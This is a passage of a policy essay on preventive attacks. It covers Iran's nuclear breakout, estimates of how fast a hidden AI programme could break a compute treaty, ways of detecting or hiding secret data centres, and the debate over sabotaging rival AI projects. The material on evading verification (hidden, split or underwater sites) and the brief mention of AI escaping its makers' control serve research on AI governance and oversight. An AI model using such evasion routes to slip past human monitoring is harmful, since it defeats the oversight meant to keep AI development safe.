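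The results were also mixed. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) collects estimates of how far the strikes set Iran back. The Defense Intelligence Agency's early assessment was "maybe a few months", the Pentagon later said one to two years, and Israel's atomic energy commission said many years. Iran's enrichment stopped, and American and Iranian officials said in 2026 that it had not resumed. Supporters of the strikes see this as the main achievement, because breakout at the bombed plants would now take longer than days.

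The strikes also ended the inspections there. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran's parliament passed a law restricting cooperation with the agency. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the bombing began, but EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) says the agency can no longer establish how much there is or where it is. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the exact location of the plant that inspectors were due to visit on June 13, or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

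Iran shares the blame for the halt in inspections, since it is legally obliged to admit inspectors. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Western governments have accused it of "stonewalling". The strikes lengthened breakout time but also made confirmation time indefinite. If a new suspicion about Iran arose now, leaders might have more time than in 2025 but no quick way to test it, which would lower the threshold for acting again. If the next strike then delayed inspections even further, each attack would make another on weak evidence more likely.

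No public evidence has emerged that Iran had decided to build a bomb. Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA had no information in June 2025 pointing to a structured weapons programme. Neither the IAEA nor the American government has publicly described evidence of secret enrichment. But nobody has been able to search the bombed sites, so this is weaker evidence of innocence than the inspections in Iraq provided before the 2003 invasion. Critics had also warned, for example in Brookings' *Is a good deal possible*, that military action might prompt Iran to build a bomb. There is no public sign that Iran has done so, and it repeated its pledge not to in a June 2026 memorandum with the United States.

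### Whether breakout estimates drove the attacks

Breakout time became prominent as a bargaining tool. *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security* (Beasley and Mehvar, 2024) argues that policymakers constructed it during the nuclear talks and then used it to pursue their own aims. A State Department official described it more neutrally to the Congressional Research Service, as "a useful metric" for setting negotiating goals. It was much less suitable for estimating when Iran would have a bomb, which is how Trump used it.

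The timing of the June 2025 attack also suggests that the estimates did not trigger it. Breakout time was already down to a week or two by 2022, and for three years neither Israel nor the United States bombed the enrichment plants. Army Recognition's *US intelligence says Iran could produce enough uranium for one nuclear bomb* reports that the American military's estimate fell from 10–15 days to under a week during part of that period. Other circumstances changed much more. Israel reportedly considered striking nuclear sites in October 2024 but held back, which Brewer attributes mainly to opposition from the Biden administration. By the following June, Trump was willing to approve an attack, Iran was weaker, its weapons research had advanced, and Israel feared that Iran would soon mass-produce missiles.

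A short breakout time lowers the probability at which leaders will act, but they may live with it for years while they think the actual probability is lower still. New evidence that raises that probability even modestly can then be enough to make them act. Iran's weapons research in 2024 may have been that evidence. If so, the breakout estimates helped cause the strikes even though they hardly changed in the final months. Israel's fears about a breakout did grow as Iran's programme advanced. But this account cannot explain why the attack had to come before an inspection due that same day, or why it depended so much on who was president in Washington. The estimates probably made leaders readier to attack, while the weapons research and a favourable opportunity determined the timing. In Trump's public case for the strikes, the estimates served mostly as justification.

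The larger war that the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026 is a clearer case. A breakout estimate of days could not have driven it, because by then nobody in American intelligence was reported to hold one. American analysts had estimated since the previous summer that Iran would need up to a year to build a weapon, and its known enrichment plants were not running. The estimate was unchanged after two months of war, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. The missing uranium was still a reason for concern, and preventing a bomb was one of Trump's stated aims, along with destroying Iran's missiles and navy. Officials also spoke of an imminent threat to American bases, and Brewer describes the opening strikes as an attempt to topple the government and wipe out its conventional forces. In April Trump said he did not care about the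 enriched uranium because it was so far underground.

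## Estimates of how fast a secret AI programme could break out

Estimates of Iran's breakout time all concerned how long it would take to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. AI has no equivalent quantity. A secret AI programme is hidden training or research that breaks an agreed limit on AI development. Governments have not yet agreed on such a limit, so every AI breakout estimate is based on a hypothetical treaty. Breakout could mean passing a limit on computing, catching up with a rival that has paused, or getting so far ahead that nobody can respond. Depending on the definition, the same hidden chips could give a breakout time of a few hours or more than ten years.

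### Passing a limit on computing

Many proposed treaties would limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a set level. One sets it at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27, so the strictest limit is a thousandth of the loosest.

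The strictest proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on AI that greatly surpasses humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

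An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, 10^24 operations take one chip about 29,000 days, or 1,000 chips 29 days. The breakout time for a hidden site then depends on its size and on the limit:

| Hidden H100s | Time to pass 10^24 | Time to pass 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
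| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months |

Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could pass the lower limit in MIRI's draft, 10^22 operations, in under three weeks. Reaching the threshold for an outright ban would take about five years, and by then better chips and methods would probably have made the model outdated.

Passing the limit is also weak evidence that a programme is dangerous. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone can download, took four or five times as much training as MIRI's draft would allow, so a programme could break the ban and still produce a weaker model than those already public. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

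The loosest limits, by contrast, could allow training that advances the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models his company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A ban at 10^27 would have allowed all of those, although the two proposals that set it there would also require a licence above 10^25.

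### Catching a paused leader

Another approach is to estimate how soon a cheating country would catch up with its rival. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled two countries that agree to pause AI development while the one that is behind secretly continues. Capability in the model ranges from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Going from 0 to 1 at full speed takes 18 months, a figure from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of regulatory proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

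The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and through knowledge that spreads from the leader, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. When the leader stops, a gap of size G therefore shrinks at a rate of a + δG. In a simple version of the model, where a stays constant, an initial gap G₀ closes after

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG₀/a)

months. The follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer, so it slows down, and catching up takes longer than the size of the lead suggests.

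Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Both figures rest on AI Futures Project estimates of a four-to-eight-month lead and a catch-up time of about a year. Working backwards from these figures, the model implies that copying must account for about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. The 12-month figure is therefore a judgement used as an input, and the model provides no evidence for it.

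Scher and colleagues are less optimistic. They think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind takes six months to catch up if it has been keeping pace entirely through its own research. Both figures could be reasonable if their sources disagree about how much China's progress depends on American work.

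In the more original part of the model, both countries obey the agreement at first. They stop developing more capable AI but continue to build data centres, and their computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling the compute for research only doubles its speed, so the follower's capacity for research doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later faces the same gap with more chips. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. If inspectors take ten months to expose cheating, they would catch a follower that cheats from the start of the pause in time, but one that starts a year later would already have overtaken the leader.

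Gan also tried followers that are closer to the leader:

| Secret programme | Months needed at the start | After 1 year of pause | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, mostly copying | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Six months behind, half the leader's compute, no copying | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Six months behind, equal compute, no copying | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

If a follower is six months behind the leader but has equal compute, it can reach the leader's current level in less than six months. It only has to repeat the leader's last six months of work, and it has more chips than the leader had then.

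This fall in catch-up time depends on the cheating country having a growing stock of chips. That is plausible if it builds data centres openly and then misuses them in ways inspectors cannot detect. It is much less plausible for a hidden site under an agreement that tracks every new chip. If the hidden stock stays fixed, the catch-up time in Gan's equations does not shrink unless better methods reduce the computing power that research needs.

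### When monitoring costs more than it is worth

Gan then asks whether both countries would choose to comply. Each outcome has a payoff, which depends on how much a country values surviving and how much it values controlling the technology:

| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival responds too late | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

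Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control is worth 4, which the countries split equally unless one breaks out and gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one develops AI and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8, or 3.2, to the country that breaks out.

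If the leader finds out in time, it restarts its own development and the two countries race. Neither country attacks the other in this model. The threat to restart is believable because the leader's payoff is 1.0 if it races and 0.6 if it waits. A country tempted to cheat therefore chooses between a certain 2.5 if it complies and a gamble that yields 3.2 if it isn't caught in time and 1.0 if it is. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

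That chance depends on how good the monitoring is and how long it has to work. Suppose monitoring produces an average of m findings of a secret programme a month, and the response window is w months. The chance of at least one finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 percent when mw is 0.383. With a 12-month window, m has to be about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. With a six-month window, m has to be twice as high.

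Better monitoring costs more, and neither country will pay more for it than the 1.5 it gains from pausing rather than racing. Monitoring at rate m costs each country 27m, so neither will accept an m above about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by that rate gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. In the model, the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months after 18.9 months of pause, and voluntary cooperation ends at that point.

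The date depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation possible until month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart its research, the 18.9 months fall to 10.9. Gan calls the inputs illustrative and also tries the much higher risks of catastrophe produced by the simulations of AI development. With these risks, restarting looks so dangerous during the first six months that the leader would rather wait, and cooperation works only from month 6.1 to 10.4. The model also assumes that every finding is true, so it leaves out the effect of false alarms.

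With just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would pay for under the main assumptions. Governments might accept the lower level of monitoring if they expect their rival to make decisions as the model assumes, but they would not if they worry that the rival is reckless.

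### Gaining a decisive lead

Catching up with a paused rival may not achieve much. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader. But the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, even if it waits until the pause ends to restart, because the follower has nobody left to copy and its own research is slow. The 12-month figure is a good measure of breakout only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could immediately use its better AI against its rival.

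A breakout has to mean more than taking the lead, because between equally capable countries, whoever cheats is ahead immediately. The lead might become decisive once the secret programme has covered what normally takes the first 12 months of full-speed development. This would take 12 months if the programme started when the pause began, but only 3.9 months if it started two years later, again because computing power has grown. Covering all 18 months of the scale would take 6.5 months from that later start.

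The AI Futures Project's own estimate is far longer. In its *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 at about the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, reports that inspectors could track down an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country hiding the rest would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage.

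This is about ten times Gan's catch-up time, but the two estimates are compatible. The follower in the model also does a little research of its own, equal to what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute could produce. It catches up in a year because it gets most of the way by copying what someone else has already achieved. A hidden project that wants a decisive lead has to go well beyond that level on its own. An official would be misusing these figures by quoting 12 months as the time China needs to win, or ten years as a period in which nothing could go wrong.

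Estimates of breakout time depend more on how breakout is defined than on any technical assumption. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and 1.5 percent of that is about 300,000. If each of them matched an H100, together they could pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in a little over two hours and the loosest limit, 10^27, in about three months. Plan A estimates that a programme with a hidden share of that size would still be more than ten years from a decisive advantage.

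### Finding a hidden data centre

A fast breakout is less of a problem if others notice it early. Published estimates of the chance of finding a hidden data centre, or how long the search would take, are scarce. Gan's figure of one finding every 31 months is the rate deterrence would require, not an estimate of what inspectors could achieve. Koopmanschap and Barten offer a rougher analysis of how small a site can get before the usual detection methods stop working.

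A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that are unusually large for such a small building. An automated classifier that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. At a site with 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. Small sites are also hard to find in electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power as a site with 100 chips.

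These results assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though they think the larger size would be hard to hide. They acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

The seabed is one conceivable hiding place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a hidden underwater site could support training on 100,000 H100s, but only under demanding conditions. Large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely hard to do underwater, and maintenance visits might reveal the site even if it was quiet.

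A secret programme may be easier to hide if its chips are split among several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could work together on one large training run. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips, and satellites might miss all of them. This is partly why they recommend tracking chips rather than searching for buildings.

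So far, public records account for fewer chips than Plan A assumes. They link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, about 78 percent, to an owner, though not necessarily to a location. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave around a million, about 5 percent, unaccounted for. Governments with access to chipmakers' sales records could probably do better. But if the hidden share were 5 percent rather than 1.5, the project would have more than three times as many chips, and the estimate of a decade would presumably shrink.

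Using several detection methods helps less than one might expect because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, a country planning to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to get caught. Suppose inspectors have a 95 percent chance of noticing illegal training at a declared site but only a 30 percent chance of finding a secret one. A careful cheat would use the secret site, so the agreement's chance of catching it is about 30 percent. Better cameras at the declared site cannot raise that figure, but satellites, informants and electricity records can if they help inspectors find secret sites.

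### What makes a breakout faster or slower

More efficient algorithms make every compute limit easier to get around. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^24 in just under four years. The hidden site with 100,000 H100s now needs ten months to do 10^27 operations. In two years, it could get the same result in about eight days. Kaplan thinks better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities.

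An agreement would probably slow a breakout by restricting research as well as training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Such a ban would be hard to enforce. According to research that Scher cites, developers needed fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the new methods in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s is half of what MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone own without monitoring.

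A hidden programme would eventually need many more chips to find out which of its ideas worked, because many methods that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important ones show their full benefit only at scale. Kaplan still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The programme would also need people with rare skills. Scher estimates that researchers relevant to frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for intelligence agencies to notice if a group of them stopped publishing and moved to the same remote town.

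New chips would be harder still to get. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three firms make the memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think building a secret factory for frontier chips will remain infeasible in the coming years. If inspectors tracked everything the known factories produced, a secret programme would have to rely on the chips it had hidden at the start. Electricity is a lesser obstacle. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 100 megawatts, which a government could supply but would find hard to disguise.

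Countries that have paused can also make their AI harder to copy. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which knowledge spreads from the leader lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to only 13.5. Protecting models from theft may therefore add a useful delay, and it doesn't require inspectors in other countries.

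The largest uncertainty is how much of the research AI could do by itself. A programme run mostly by AI would need fewer people whom intelligence agencies could watch, and it could add researchers by copying software. Current models are not yet good at inventing training methods, which is the most relevant task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a test in which two models tried to invent a method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method.

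These results suggest that a secret programme starting now would still depend on human researchers for new ideas. They are a poor guide to the breakouts in Gan's model, where the pause begins only once AI can automate machine-learning engineering. In Plan A, the pause begins later still, when a hidden programme might have AI researchers as good as the best human ones.

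## The argument that leaders will apply the one percent rule to AI

A government that suspected a secret AI programme would probably know far less about it than outsiders knew about Iran's uranium. Its leaders might then reason as Cheney reportedly did in 2001 and treat a small chance of a hidden breakthrough as a certainty. The argument that they will do so has five premises:

1. A secret lead in AI could be decisive and impossible to reverse.
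2. The response window may be shorter than the confirmation time.
3. The evidence will stay ambiguous.
4. Leaders will have some means of stopping the programme.
5. Leaders who believe all this will act on small probabilities.

No official or prominent author appears to have applied the one percent doctrine to AI by name, so the argument is an inference from analogy. The title of Chorev and Predd's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) resembles the doctrine, but they argue for planning around bad outcomes, which fits the milder reading of Cheney's remark as a call to investigate.

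Writers on AI and war have debated all five premises, mostly with an open race between the United States and China in mind. A hidden programme that breaks a treaty is harder to observe than an open one, but it also has fewer chips.

### From the TIME essay to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued early on that stopping AI might require force. In a 2023 essay for TIME, he called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. If a country outside the agreement violated it, he wrote, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025). A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes a passage in which he also says governments should rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

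Yudkowsky expected superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone built it with methods like today's, so he was not reasoning from a one percent chance. The airstrike he proposed would enforce a rule that its target already knew about. The trigger would be an intelligence report that a country was building a large cluster of AI chips. He did not say how reliable the report had to be, so the strike could still rest on a small probability that the report was true.

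*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, predicts that states would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project even without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, and they think no great power would let a rival build it alone. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, or endanger everyone if it lost control. They therefore expect other states to disable the project before it is finished.

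They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to wreck a project before it can do harm. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares it to American "preemption" of Iran's nuclear development. By the usual definition that was prevention, because nobody had detected Iran preparing an attack.

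A worried state would begin its sabotage with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres, and might finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe states will behave this way by default. They want governments to make the situation safer by discussing red lines, agreeing on the steps of escalation, putting data centres far from cities and letting each other inspect them.

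A state that follows this strategy needs to know how many chips its rival has, where they are, and what the rival's leading scientists are working on. Above all, it needs to know whether AI systems have begun to develop their successors without human help. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this an "intelligence recursion" and offer it as the clearest example of a red line.

MAIM does not specify a probability at which sabotage becomes justified. But Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and the possibility of sudden breakthroughs could push states into "early or miscalculated escalation", which is close to the argument from the one percent rule. They attribute this danger to the race for superintelligence itself and say that their proposals would reduce the danger.

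### Whether a lead would be decisive

The belief that a lead could be decisive depends mostly on automated research. A country whose AI can do all the work of improving AI could run far more digital researchers than it has human ones, and its lead of a few months might grow too large for anyone to close. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such a country to develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and perhaps to escape nuclear deterrence. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". They argue that AI companies are planning for automated research, and that a government cannot base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

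James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that any of this would overturn nuclear deterrence. He makes his argument in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from Perry World House and RAND. A disarming strike would have to eliminate nearly all of an opponent's nuclear weapons at once, and the attacker could not test the plan first. The defender could move its launchers at random, use decoys and keep its missiles off computer networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in by sea. Fearon concludes that a country with much better AI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one.

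In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, questions whether there would be a single decisive moment. He expects "a thousand incremental steps", with AI far ahead of humans in some fields and less useful in others. Scientists would still have to test its discoveries and factories would have to build its inventions, which could take years. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a rival might also steal the leading model.

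Fearon's argument is convincing for countries with large, well-hidden nuclear forces, but it gives little reassurance to those without them. It also does not cover an AI that escapes its makers' control, which would threaten nuclear powers too. The chance that a lead would be decisive is therefore uncertain but too high to ignore.

That conclusion applies mainly to large projects, since a programme small enough to hide might need a decade or more to gain a decisive lead. The premise is stronger if a pause begins after AI can already do most research, because a small hidden site might then achieve much more.

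### How much time there would be

Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put superintelligence months to years after AI research is fully automated, which would leave rivals "plenty of time to disrupt" the process. MIRI's essay had objected that the process might move too fast for anyone to identify and respond to. It also argued that automated research is about as late a red line as a state could choose, since very little separates permitted uses of such AI from dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that inspections could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins.

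Even several months may be too short for confirmation. American inspectors took about nine months to get into the tunnels at Kumchang-ri, where they only had to look at the site and measure it. A team visiting a data centre would have to find out what its chips had been computing, possibly weeks after the computation ended. Governments could shorten this delay by agreeing on inspections in advance, but they have not yet done so.

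Very fast AI progress would not necessarily lead to more attacks. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney points out that a rival might not notice a very rapid takeoff until it was over, and that a slow one might never produce a decisive lead. Leaders would therefore feel pressure to act on thin evidence mainly when progress is fast enough to frighten them but slow enough for them to notice, a range Delaney puts at months to years.

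Writers disagree about whether it would be safer to get through this period quickly. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure what the others can do, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage argues, by contrast, that racing makes developers cut corners on safety and security. He also warns that a state that thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first". Kreps's proposal depends on openness, but states that fear losing a race have strong reasons to hide what they are doing.

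### What a rival could observe

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to count, but are not reliable measures of how close a country is to superintelligence. He imagines American analysts watching China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is making rapid progress, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. They could also miss a new algorithm that needs few chips. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that surprised American policymakers and AI developers in January 2025.

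Spying would help, but an agent who can see how a rival's model works may also be able to steal it, so the rival cannot easily tell monitoring from theft. A country that fears sabotage also has a reason to spread false information that understates its progress. Once its rivals learn that it does this, they may stop believing it even when it tells the truth.

Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic, partly because security at most AI companies is "remarkably lax". This was a reasonable point about the visibility of private American companies in 2025, but it applies less to a secret government programme, whose managers would choose staff and sites to guard against spies. Arnold also thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones.

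Better access would not remove all the ambiguity, because there is no clear point where ordinary AI work becomes a bid for dominance. Wildeford and Delaney contrast this with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, visible and usually traceable. A country can add computing power and automate its research a little at a time, and each step will look much like the last. MIRI's essay adds that a model built to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, whatever its developers intended. Developers have trouble predicting what their next model can do, and a foreign government would have even more trouble.

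Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. If talks fail to make a line clear, early and limited sabotage can show where it is.

A vague line can help deterrence, because a state that doesn't know exactly where the line is may stay well back from it. But vagueness doesn't help the state deciding whether to attack, which still has to judge whether its rival has done something intolerable. The vaguer the line, the easier it is for frightened officials to decide that an innocent rival has crossed it.

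Inspections would be the obvious remedy, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could demand them by threatening sabotage. MIRI's essay calls this circular, since a state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations that it needs those inspections to detect. It could instead threaten targets it can already see, such as civilian data centres or sites unrelated to AI, but this would be blackmail against a country that might have done nothing wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja think that states would accept inspections willingly to avoid an uncontrolled race. That seems possible between governments that already want a deal, but much less likely when one is accusing the other.

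### What sabotage could achieve

Large AI projects are currently vulnerable because they depend on chips from a fragile supply chain and on huge, hot and expensive data centres that developers cannot easily put underground. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think that powerful states could seriously disrupt a rival's work, and that defending against every kind of attack would slow the rival down.

Critics doubt that disruption would be enough. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they could go back to an earlier version if someone tampered with it. MIRI's essay mentions Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. The worm is often considered a great success, but it probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In war games the essay's author attended, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed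 both sides but never stopped either.

Physical attacks could do more damage, but at a much higher risk. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was RAND's first critique of MAIM. Mazarr later summarised it, saying that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks can be dangerous too. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one.

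Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. The rival would learn which methods frighten others most, and might choose safer ones. It would also have to spend money on protection instead of research. They argue that if the rival hardened its facilities and refused to negotiate, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

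The last claim is dangerous because a country that expects an attack has a good reason to protect its data centres whether or not it is cheating. Iraq had no banned stockpiles in 2002, but Saddam was ambiguous about his weapons partly to deter Iran. An accuser that treated self-defence as proof of guilt could provoke that supposed proof by making threats.

Researchers at RAND want the opposite policy. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while spreading out and protecting their own so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to deter conflict over AI. Protecting facilities would reduce the temptation to strike on a weak suspicion, but it would also make a real and reckless project harder to stop. The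 choice therefore depends partly on whether one fears a mistaken attack more than a runaway AI.

A more basic obstacle to sabotaging a hidden programme is that the attacker first has to find the site. American bombers missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991 because the United States did not know where it was. An attacker that cannot find the secret site may instead go after the rival's known data centres, which would harm ordinary users and might leave the secret programme running.

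Some means of interference will almost certainly be available, but the options differ greatly in how probable the threat must be to justify using them. Suppose the loss from a real programme is 1,000 units. A small covert cyberattack prevents 5 percent of it and does 1 unit of harm if the target is innocent. Ignoring any other harm, its threshold is 1/(50 + 1), or about 2 percent. A missile strike that prevents half the loss but does 100 units of harm to an innocent target has a threshold of 100/(500 + 100), or about 17 percent. If leaders do act on very weak evidence, they will probably try covert measures first. But the target may discover the operation and retaliate, which would raise the harm above 1 unit and the threshold above 2 percent.

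### Whether leaders would act on small probabilities

Nobody has faced this decision yet, so the evidence comes from exercises, models and expert judgement. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a strategy game in which teams play governments and companies in an AI race. Teams playing governments sometimes used military force to stop the leader when they thought they were falling behind, and the game's developers said concern about this had been rising. But players may be more willing to fight than real leaders, because they don't have to live with the results of a war and the game is about dangerous AI races.

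RAND's exercise *Infinite Potential* went differently. Participants heard intelligence reports that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) within 12 months. They then learned that an American company claimed to have reached AGI. They focused on finding out what was happening in both countries and on how the government should work with AI companies. This was a sensible way to handle an alarming but unconfirmed report, and it resembles Tenet's response to Mahmood and Majeed.

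In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, RAND's main study of the question, Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. The newsletter Import AI quotes their conclusion that an attack is most likely when leaders expect decisive and lasting advantages from being first. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from gaining one. If that is right, the greater risk comes from a country that already has AGI, which might attack a weaker rival merely because it suspects the rival is catching up.

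Delaney gives rough estimates of how China would respond to an American bid for superintelligence. He puts the chance that China would expect a near-total loss of power if the United States developed superintelligence alone at 70 percent. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months. Together, these estimates give a 42 percent chance of serious sabotage. He then gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down after such sabotage, which brings the probability that MAIM works as described to about 25 percent.

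These figures are one researcher's guesses, but they are compatible with the low probability of war in the RAND study, because Delaney counts cyberattacks and deniable damage to data centres as well as missile strikes. Karl Mueller of RAND suggests in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that Chinese leaders may prefer to let American companies do the expensive work and then copy it. In that case, attacking those companies would destroy the work that China hoped to use. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe AI competition as gradual, with no approaching moment of defeat.

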